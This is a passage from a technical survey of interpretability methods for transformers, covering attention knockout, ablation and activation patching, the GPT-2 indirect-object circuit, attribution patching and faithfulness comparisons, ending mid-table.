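In video models, knockout can measure how much information moves between frames. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an image model, on videos and gave it eight frames per video. In the first 16 layers, they then blocked each frame's tokens from attending to earlier frames. Among questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell by 18.0% for scene changes, 44.8% for directions of movement and 60.8% for counting moving objects. In one example, the model's description of a person's action changed from standing up to sitting on a chair.

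Kim and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping only the edges they had found important through knockouts. They kept edges between frames and from the question to the video in early and middle layers, and edges from the last position to the question in middle and later layers. They removed all edges from the last position to the video.

| Edges kept in the 7B model | Share of edges | TVBench accuracy | TOMATO accuracy |
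|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 51.5 | 30.2 |
| Selected by knockout | 42% | 51.2 | 29.2 |
| Random selection | 42% | 40.1 | 23.1 |

The selected edges were nearly enough to preserve the model's performance, while the same number of random edges was not. The similar result on TOMATO is stronger support than the one on TVBench, because the researchers had used TVBench tasks to find the edges.

In models for still images, the order of the prompt affects which edges matter. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 pairs of images and yes/no questions. In all 36 layers, they blocked the answer position from attending to the question, the image or a random stretch of text. Without a block, accuracy was 0.576 with the question before the image and 0.588 with it after. The table shows how each block changed accuracy.

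| Blocked from the answer position | Question before image | Question after image |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text of the same size | +0.004 | −0.008 |

Whether the question or the image came last, only blocking the part of the prompt nearest the answer made a difference. A possible explanation is that tokens in the last part act as relays. They can attend to the earlier part, so the answer position can get information about both the image and the question from them.

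Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model takes information from the question at answer time only when the question follows the image. They acknowledge that this covers only information taken directly from the question tokens. When the question comes first, its content can still reach the answer through the image tokens, so the +0.004 in the table doesn't mean that the model made no use of the question.

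Audio models route information differently for different tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, joined pairs of recordings and gave them to four models. When the models transcribed speech, joining the recordings raised the word error rate by only 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points. When the models answered questions about the sounds, accuracy in three of them fell from at least 85% on single recordings to between 35% and 67% on joined ones.

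To investigate the difference, Zhang and colleagues ran knockouts with five-layer windows. Transcription generally degraded most when the answer tokens could not attend to the audio. Question answering usually degraded more when the prompt tokens could not attend to the audio, or when the answer tokens could not attend to the prompt. This suggests that the prompt tokens pass audio information to the answer tokens in question answering but matter less in transcription. The experiment doesn't directly explain the failures on joined recordings, because it used standard recordings that the models handled well.

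### Layers with no single edge to cut

Knockout relies on attention keeping a separate key and value for every earlier token. Some layers in hybrid models, such as the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5-2B, instead combine all past tokens into one state. Jumle could patch the state at the name's position in this model but could not run the matching knockout, because these layers have no single edge to remove.

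In Mamba, a model built entirely from state-space layers, researchers can calculate how much one token contributes to a later position's state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes an attempt to block a token by subtracting this contribution. The model could often still use information from the token, because each Mamba layer first blends every position with the three before it. The next three positions therefore also held information about the token, which the subtraction did not remove.

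## Ablating and patching heads and paths

Attention knockout cuts links between positions. Researchers can also replace the entire output of a component, such as an attention head, and measure how the model's answer changes. A well-chosen replacement can show which heads carry information about a word and what they pass on.

The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied the task that Ferrando and Voita later used to test information flow routes. GPT-2 small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference by the logit difference, which is the score (logit) for the right name minus the score for the wrong one:

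$$D = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 such sentences, $D$ averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

### What replaces a head's output

Suppose a head's output has two entries. The first is 10 in every sentence of this kind, and later layers rely on it. The second is 1 when the answer is the first name and −1 when the answer is the second name. In the example sentence, the head outputs (10, 1). The table shows three ways to ablate it.

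| Method | Substitute | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | (0, 0) | What happens without anything the head writes? |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over a reference set | (10, 0) | What happens without the information that varies across the set? |
| Resample ablation | The head's output on another input | (10, −1) | What happens if the head carries that input's information instead? |

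Zero ablation removes the constant 10 along with the information about the names, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and used mean ablation instead. They took the mean over sentences in which they had replaced the names with three unrelated ones. A mean over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which is part of what the model needs.

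Mean ablation has its own problem, because no sentence makes this head output (10, 0). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports Chan and colleagues' argument that zero and mean ablation both take a model too far from states it can actually reach. Resample ablation uses a real output, but its effect depends on which input that output comes from. Here it reverses the signal about the names, so it changes the second entry twice as much as mean ablation does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same change.

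### Patching in both directions

Activation patching starts with two prompts, a clean one and a corrupted one. Changing the second "John" in the example to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose answer is "John". A researcher can then copy a state in either direction:

- Noising copies a state from the corrupted run into the clean run, to see whether the right answer disappears. Resample ablation is the same operation.
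- Denoising copies a state from the clean run into the corrupted run, to see whether the right answer returns.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the result of denoising as the share of the lost logit difference that the patch restores:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

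If $D$ is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch, the patch has recovered half of the difference between the two runs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that noising tests whether a state is necessary to keep the behavior, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, therefore offers noising, denoising and zero ablation as separate modes.

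Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates states that carry the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates states that carry the language. Neither experiment would detect components that only recognize a question about places.

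Denoising also attributes the effects of earlier components to later ones. A head's clean output includes whatever earlier layers contributed to it, so restoring that output can recover the answer while those layers remain corrupted. In the extreme case, restoring the final vector at the last position always recovers the answer, but it doesn't show how the model computed it.

### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

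Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component. Path patching changes it for only one of them. To test whether head A affects head B's query directly, Wang and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with different names, and keep every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again with A's output taken from the other sentence and all other heads held at their original outputs.
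3. Record the query that B would compute in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replace only B's query with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

The change in $D$ measures the effect of the path from A to B's query. Holding the other heads fixed rules out routes through a third head, but the path may still pass through feed-forward networks.

Wang and colleagues began with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. They found a circuit (a set of components responsible for one behavior) containing 26 of the model's 144 heads. The table shows the main route through the example sentence.

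| Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | That the word before "went" is "John" |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | Second "John" | First "John", or "went" | That the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Second "John" | A signal to attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | "to" | "Mary" | The name "Mary" |

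The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) work by changing the name movers' queries, a kind of influence that attention rollout does not account for. Wang and colleagues tested what information these heads pass on by patching in their outputs from altered sentences. $D$ fell from 3.55 to −0.99 when the patch reversed only the information about the repeated name's position, to 1.77 when it reversed only the information about which name was repeated, and to −3.16 when it reversed both. These heads therefore pass on mostly position information, which affects where later heads attend.

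Two other heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads may help the model avoid overconfident mistakes.

Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the negative name movers or any of the backup heads described below, matched the full model about as well. Good performance therefore doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09 in $D$.

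### Redundant heads and heads that need each other

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. $D$ fell by only 5% because other heads began to copy the name instead.

A simpler example shows why redundancy is hard to detect. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when heads A and B carry their clean outputs, and 0 when they carry corrupted ones. In one model, either head can supply the answer, so $D = 4(a + b - ab)$. In another, the answer requires both, so $D = 4ab$.

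| Experiment | $D$ if either head is enough | $D$ if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupt one head | 4 | 0 |
| Corrupt both heads | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Restore one head | 4 | 0 |
| Restore both heads | 4 | 4 |

When two heads are redundant, noising them one at a time reveals neither, although noising both together destroys the answer. Denoising them one at a time reveals both. When two heads need each other, noising reveals both and denoising reveals neither. Heimersheim and Nanda use this contrast to explain why a researcher may need both noising and denoising.

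Testing pairs would reveal both patterns, but even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review, describes early work that removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. Some of those heads may do little, while others may have duplicates, and single-head ablations can't distinguish the two cases.

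### When later layers compensate

In the redundancy example, both heads always supply the answer. GPT-2's backup heads instead change their behavior when the name movers are ablated, so an ablation partly measures how the rest of the network reacts.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this reaction in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They resample-ablated whole layers rather than single heads. For each layer, they compared the total effect of ablating it with its direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's logit with all other layers held fixed. The total effect was usually smaller, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, which would tend to make the total effect larger.

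This happened partly because a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, and partly because late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, ablating a layer that added 2 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

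Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the remaining 30% is usually enough to make an important component visible. That is reasonable for the Chinchilla results, but a 5% drop after removing all three name movers would be easy to overlook. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addressed the problem more directly in GPT-2 small by removing the main heads first and then testing the others. When researchers ablated heads individually in the intact model, a known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

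The cause of compensation is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but McGrath's model was trained without it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes some of the apparent repair on the indirect-object task to heads that already oppose the main heads in an ordinary run. Removing a main head also removes what they were opposing, so the output recovers without any head taking over the lost function.

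*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these effects in GPT-2 XL. After ten heads that retrieve information from the context were ablated, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from backup contributions and the rest from weaker opposition and the final normalization. Compensation also appeared when the study stored the heads' weights at low precision instead of zeroing their outputs, so it is not limited to zero ablation.

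### Unusual states

A patched model may enter a state that no real text produces. Zhang and Nanda tested this by corrupting the second "John" in two ways. They replaced it with the other name, which leaves a normal sentence, or added random noise to its embedding.

In clean runs, the name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the name reversed the roles of the two names. With noise, the heads gave a weight of 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered all of the logit difference in the replacement experiment but only about half in the noise experiment. The noise seems to have both removed the information and damaged the mechanism.

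Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones where possible. This avoids artificial inputs, but the network can still enter an artificial state because a patched run combines one head's output from one sentence with the rest of the network's state from another.

### Results that depend on the metric and the corruption

The two corruptions also identified different heads. When Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right name, replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and no name movers.

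The results also depended on which words were corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" found all three with almost every method. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, since each corruption removes different information.

Measuring patching effects by probability can miss heads that reduce the correct answer's logit. With the second name replaced, the correct name's probability averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two negative name movers, although measuring the logit difference detected it. Probability also distorts the size of effects. Adding 2 to a word's logit raises its probability to 0.73 if it starts at 0.27, but only to 0.007 if it starts at 0.001.

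The logit difference can overstate recovery. A corrupted run usually favors the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the two logits separately and comparing several metrics.

Mazaheri (2026) shows in *Gathered, Not Admitted* how much the metric can matter in a recent model, Qwen3.6-27B. The model had to identify a passage's language and use it to choose an answer. Mazaheri patched in states from passages in other languages and measured how highly a readout of the model's internal state ranked the new language among all words.

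On a logarithmic scale of rank, patching at layer 39 had at least 17 times the effect of patching at any layer tested below the middle of the network. On a percentile scale, where rank 1 and rank 25 differ by only 0.0001, the ratio was between 1.1 and 2.7, and the data could not rule out equal effects. Attention's output at layer 39 also appeared as influential as the full vector on the percentile scale, but only 85% as influential on the logarithmic scale. Mazaheri notes that separating their effects would require path patching, which was not part of the study.

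### Patching one direction within a state

A head or feed-forward network may carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in its state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warn that this can produce the expected answer through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the problem with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and then into an output $y$:

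$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad\qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The output equals the input, and the information travels through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

We can patch the run on input 1, where $h = (1, 0, 1)$, along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, using the run on input 5. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has the same effect on the output as changing the input to 5, but it does so by using the difference in $h_1$ between the runs to activate $h_2$, leaving $h_3$ unchanged.

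Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the indirect-object task. They trained a single direction in a feed-forward network of GPT-2 small to reverse the position signal. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the network's whole hidden state slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the network's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the running vector that the layers add to, the same test lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

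Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion", arguing that such directions reflect real facts about how the network represents information. They also argue that the trained direction failed to find the position signal at all, because it changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases.

Their other argument is that the removal test rejects even $h_3$, the obviously correct direction in the small network. After removing the part that cannot affect the output, they get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but only because they leave the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, gives 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that can affect it. The small network shows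 how a dormant route can arise but is a poor test of how to detect one.

Patching the whole state avoids searching for a direction that produces the desired answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains why such a search can find unusual effects in attention. If a token has a small attention weight $\alpha$, its score must rise by about $\log(1/\alpha)$ before the weight becomes large, which is about 7 for a weight of 0.001. A trained direction can raise the score this much even where patching in the whole state from a real input does not.

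### Scoring ablation and patching together

Since ablation and patching can each mislead, some recent work reports both for the same heads. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, some B and some C, and measured how changing the counts shifted its preference between two arbitrary answer words. They call this shift the count effect, $\Delta$. For each set of heads, they computed two scores:

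$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|} \qquad\qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

$\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the count effect that remains after zero ablation. $\Gamma$ is the shift from replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over prompts that have the opposite count. The recovery score averages both directions of patching. A score of 1 is perfect, and the score drops if a patch shifts the answer too far or too little.

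| Order of symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All B first | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| All C first | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Random heads from the same layers removed no more than 7% of the effect. With all C first, the selected heads scored only 0.66 on removal, so other components probably contributed. A simpler selection method that ranked heads by sensitivity would have looked better on ablation alone, because it raised removal to 0.70 in that case, but it lowered recovery to 0.65.

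Li and colleagues also tested whether the findings carried over to ordinary language. The model read reports such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" and judged which state had more support. Ablating eight heads chosen using only symbolic prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

### Attribution patching

Patching each component separately requires at least one run per component, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. If $a_i$ is a component's current state, $a_i'$ the substitute and $M$ the metric, the estimated effect is

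$$\Delta_i \approx (a_i' - a_i) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the substitute. In the redundancy example, it correctly gives zero for corrupting either redundant head alone in the clean run. But the two estimates also add up to zero, while corrupting both heads lowers $D$ by 4. For the heads that depend on each other, the estimates add up to a drop of 8, twice the true drop.

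Even for one head, the estimate can fail badly when attention is saturated, with nearly all the weight on one token. Suppose a head splits its attention between "Mary" and "John", and the score for "Mary" is 8 higher than for "John" in the clean run and 8 lower in the corrupted run. The weight on "Mary" falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003. But the softmax is almost flat at the clean run's scores, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of only 0.005.

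*AtP* (2024) corrects this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the steps after it. It also found that attribution patching can miss components whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel, so it randomly drops parts of the backward pass to keep the same effects from cancelling every time.

Another remedy is to average the gradient at several points between the two inputs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) takes the gradient at the midpoint of each step. In the attention example, if the score changes evenly, four midpoints give an estimated fall of 0.86, much closer to the true 0.999. Each extra point requires another backward pass.

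Researchers can also use attribution patching to choose where to make exact measurements. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the method's error in GPT-2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags estimates that look unreliable and corrects only those, using information about how the gradient changes.

### Attribution graphs and fixed attention

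Attribution graphs divide a model's internal states into learned features and estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. Versions that hold attention patterns fixed can show what a head moved from one position to another, but not why it attended to the first position.

In the indirect-object circuit, such a graph could trace "Mary" through the name movers to the output. It would miss the main contribution of the S-inhibition heads, which change the name movers' queries and so determine which name they copy. How much this omission matters varies with the behavior. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which steering a model's tendency to refuse requests lost only 8.83% of its performance when all attention scores were frozen.

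## How the methods compare on faithfulness

Most of these methods first appeared in papers that compared them with a few alternatives, using a model, task and measure chosen for that paper. Studies that run several methods on the same model allow a fairer comparison. Some of these studies test a method by removing parts of the input, such as words or image patches, and others by removing parts of the network.

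### Early tests on images and text

In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues tested explanations of ViT-base, an image classifier, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked pixels from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the classifier's average accuracy with 10% to 90% of each image masked.

| Method | Accuracy, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) |
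|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Relevance × gradient, last layer only | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| Relevance × gradient, all layers | 17.03 | 54.16 |

The last row is the paper's own gradient-based version of rollout, which did best in both tests. Combining layers helped raw attention a great deal but added little once the scores included gradients. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient-based scores from the last layer alone beat plain rollout over the whole network. The comparison didn't include random maps, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any method was.

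The same paper's test on BERT measured how well each method found the passages in film reviews that people had marked as evidence. The gradient method did best again, but this test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later masked words in BERT models and found that rollout did worse than raw attention on four of five datasets.

Removal can also check whether a highlighted token supports the prediction or opposes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, took the token $x^*$ with the largest score $w(x^*)$, ignoring its sign, and measured how far the model's confidence in its predicted class $\hat{y}$ fell without that token:

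$$\Delta C = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } x^*)$$

An explanation fails the test if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Raw attention and rollout give only positive scores, so they fail when removing the top token makes the model more confident. In one example, a business review praised "good service" but also mentioned "horrible garbage", and the model judged it negative. Raw attention gave both phrases positive scores, although the praise counted against the prediction.

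Liu and colleagues tested nine methods on eight architectures. Only two of the architectures, VisualBERT and LXMERT, were transformers, and both answer questions about images. The table shows how often several versions of attention failed on three datasets.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
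| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × absolute value of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

The sign of the gradient helps because it separates tokens that support the prediction from tokens that oppose it. Using the gradient's absolute value loses this distinction but also reduced failures, so part of the improvement came from picking a different top token. Among methods designed for transformers, gradient-weighted rollout performed well.

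Liu and colleagues found that raw attention in LXMERT failed their test on about 40% of inputs but matched or beat attention × gradient on two ordinary removal measures. They explain that those measures cover many tokens, which can hide an error about the top one. Their test ignores the size of the effect, so a rise in confidence of 0.001 counts the same as a rise of 0.5.

### Learning which heads to trust

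AT2, which gives each attention head a learned coefficient, provides the clearest evidence that attention weights can predict the effects of removing input tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues train it on 2,000 examples of a model's responses, running 32 random ablations on each. An ablation removes each input token with probability one half by blocking attention to it in every head and layer.

For each ablation, the method records the probability $p$ of a sentence in the original response and converts it to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with these log-odds. The coefficients start out equal, so training begins with averaged attention and improves on it.

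To see what the coefficients change, suppose a model has two heads, and training gives coefficients of 0.9 to head A and 0.1 to head B.

| Sentence | Attention, head A | Attention, head B | Average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Averaging ranks sentence 3 highest because of head B. AT2 ranks it lowest because, during training, head B's attention did little to predict the effects of removing sentences.

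Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on six datasets with 400 examples each. In four of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarized articles or answered questions from a text. In the other two, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generated intermediate thoughts before responding, and the task was to find which thoughts and passages influenced the response. They mainly compared AT2 with a method that fits a separate linear model to each example, using 32 to 256 ablations each time.

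AT2 performed about as well as this method did with many ablations. It consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method on the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

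Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a response takes less than half as long as one run. AT2 therefore takes less total time, including training, than a method that needs 32 runs per example once there are more than about 2,000 examples.

A fixed set of coefficients can predict the effects of removal in new texts, so attention weights must hold some information about influence. Averaging across heads obscures this information because it treats every head as equally reliable. Since the coefficients carry over between datasets, a head's reliability seems to be a fairly stable property of the model. But the location of the reliable heads varies between models. The largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini, while in Llama 3.1 8B they were spread more evenly.

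A head can have a large coefficient without carrying the information it attends to. It may attend to the same words as another head that does carry the information, in which case its weights would predict the effects of removing those words even if ablating the head changed nothing. In the knockout experiments on Laya, attention weights likewise did not identify the heads in which blocking mattered. AT2 can therefore show which words influenced a response but not the route their information took.

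### Recent tests on images and reasoning

The same approach works for images. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied four models that reason in text about a picture. They divided each picture into regions of similar content and learned one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. The table gives average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task.

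| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Random scores reached an LDS of 0.31 instead of 0, probably because any set of positive scores adds up to more when more of the image remains. Averaged attention was therefore only slightly better than chance on this measure. Learned coefficients matched AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, and took about a hundredth of the time.

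The coefficients transferred less well than AT2's did for text. When Kang and colleagues trained them on one kind of task and tested them on another, the LDS was 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 when they trained and tested on the same kind. The predictions also became less accurate about a fifth of the way through reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, possibly because the training data included only correct answers. This limits the method in practice, because wrong answers are often the ones people want to explain.

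*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of written reasoning depended on earlier steps and on the question. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one step at a time, records the change in the log-probability of each later step, and fits a linear model to the results. With only one deletion per step, the fitted scores are essentially the measured changes.

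AttriCoT was compared with three alternatives. Thought Anchors masks one sentence at a time and measures how the probabilities of all possible next tokens change. The second method sets attention weights to zero in a single layer and estimates the effect on the output with a much shallower network. The third asks a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to rank the steps. Each method was judged by deleting up to 20% of the earlier steps, in the order it ranked them, and measuring how far the log-probability of the later step fell. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K math problems, where higher is better.

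| Method | DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Ranking by GPT-OSS-120B | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Zeroed attention, one layer | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |

AttriCoT outperformed Thought Anchors by 3% to 19%. On four other datasets, it was ahead in every case but one. A version that also deleted random pairs of steps needed twice as many runs and improved the GSM8K results by less than 1%.

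The weak result for zeroed attention doesn't count against attention knockout in general. Knockout usually blocks attention in several layers at once, which this test did not do. The test also skipped most of the layers that would normally process the change.

### Tests that remove components

When a method identifies heads or connections instead of words, the usual test is to keep the components it ranks highest and ablate everything else. Let $m$ be a measure of the behavior, such as the logit difference. With $N$ for the full network, $C$ for the chosen circuit and $\varnothing$ for a network with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

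$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the logit difference is 3.5 in the full network, 0 with everything ablated and 2.8 in the circuit, the circuit's faithfulness score is 0.8. A large enough circuit will always score well, so a fair test has to compare circuits of several sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that did this by measuring the area under the curve of faithfulness against size.

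The *MIB* benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) covers four tasks and five models. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and mask optimization, which learns which components to switch off while preserving the model's behavior. The benchmark can also test information flow routes. In a later competition that used the benchmark, combining several methods helped, as did dropping components whose effects were unstable.

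This result favors methods that estimate the effects of ablation, which is also how the benchmark tests circuits. A circuit's faithfulness score can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that make the correct answer less likely, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2, so a larger area doesn't always mean a closer match to the full model.

Comparing a method's results with a known circuit avoids this gap, but the circuit must be reliable. The usual choice is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues found by patching activations between sentences with different names. That procedure can't detect heads that do the same thing in every sentence, so a method that reports such heads looks wrong even if the model needs them.

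Single-head ablations also detect backup heads poorly unless researchers remove the main heads first, so the same method can look poor or excellent on a known circuit depending on how they apply it.

Mueller and colleagues also compared ways of locating a concept within a single vector. Distributed alignment search, which uses labeled examples to learn a direction for the concept, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a vector from a small number of active features, were no better than individual neurons. In the competition, more flexible nonlinear methods improved on the earlier results. Makelov and colleagues' concern about trained directions applies to these methods too, since a more flexible search has more ways to produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

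### Why rollout's results vary so much

Rollout correlated strongly with removal in one study and not at all in others.

| Study | Model | Task | Correlation with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and Zuidema | Six-layer encoder trained only on the task | Singular or plural verb | 0.71 |
| *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* | BERT, pretrained | Singular or plural word | −0.10 |
| *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* | BERT, fine-tuned | Singular or plural word | −0.07 |
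| You and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuned | Sentiment, short reviews | 0.08 |
| You and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuned | Sentiment, long reviews | 0.04 |

The task can't fully explain the difference, because the results of 0.71 and −0.10 both involve singular and plural forms. The small encoder did classify a sentence from its CLS token, while BERT filled in a hidden word, but fine-tuning BERT on its task barely changed the correlation.

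All the low correlations come from models pretrained on general text. Depth alone doesn't explain them, because DistilBERT and the small encoder both have six layers, yet rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13 in DistilBERT and 0.54 in the small encoder. One likely cause is that rollout gives full credit to BERT's special tokens, which receive a lot of attention but contribute little content.

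A few such tokens can turn a positive correlation negative. Suppose rollout ranks four words in the same order as their blank-out scores, for a rank correlation of 1. Suppose it also ranks two special tokens above all the words, although blanking out either token has less effect than blanking out any word. If rollout orders these two tokens correctly relative to each other, the correlation over all six tokens is −0.37.

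Special tokens are probably only part of the explanation, because heads in a pretrained model also do many jobs unrelated to the task, and rollout weights all heads equally. No study has varied these factors one at a time. The correlations are also not fully comparable, because You and colleagues correlated the scores themselves, while the other two studies correlated ranks.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

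You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves. The table shows this gap (larger is better) alongside each method's correlation with leave-one-out scores.

| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Gap, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Gap, long reviews |
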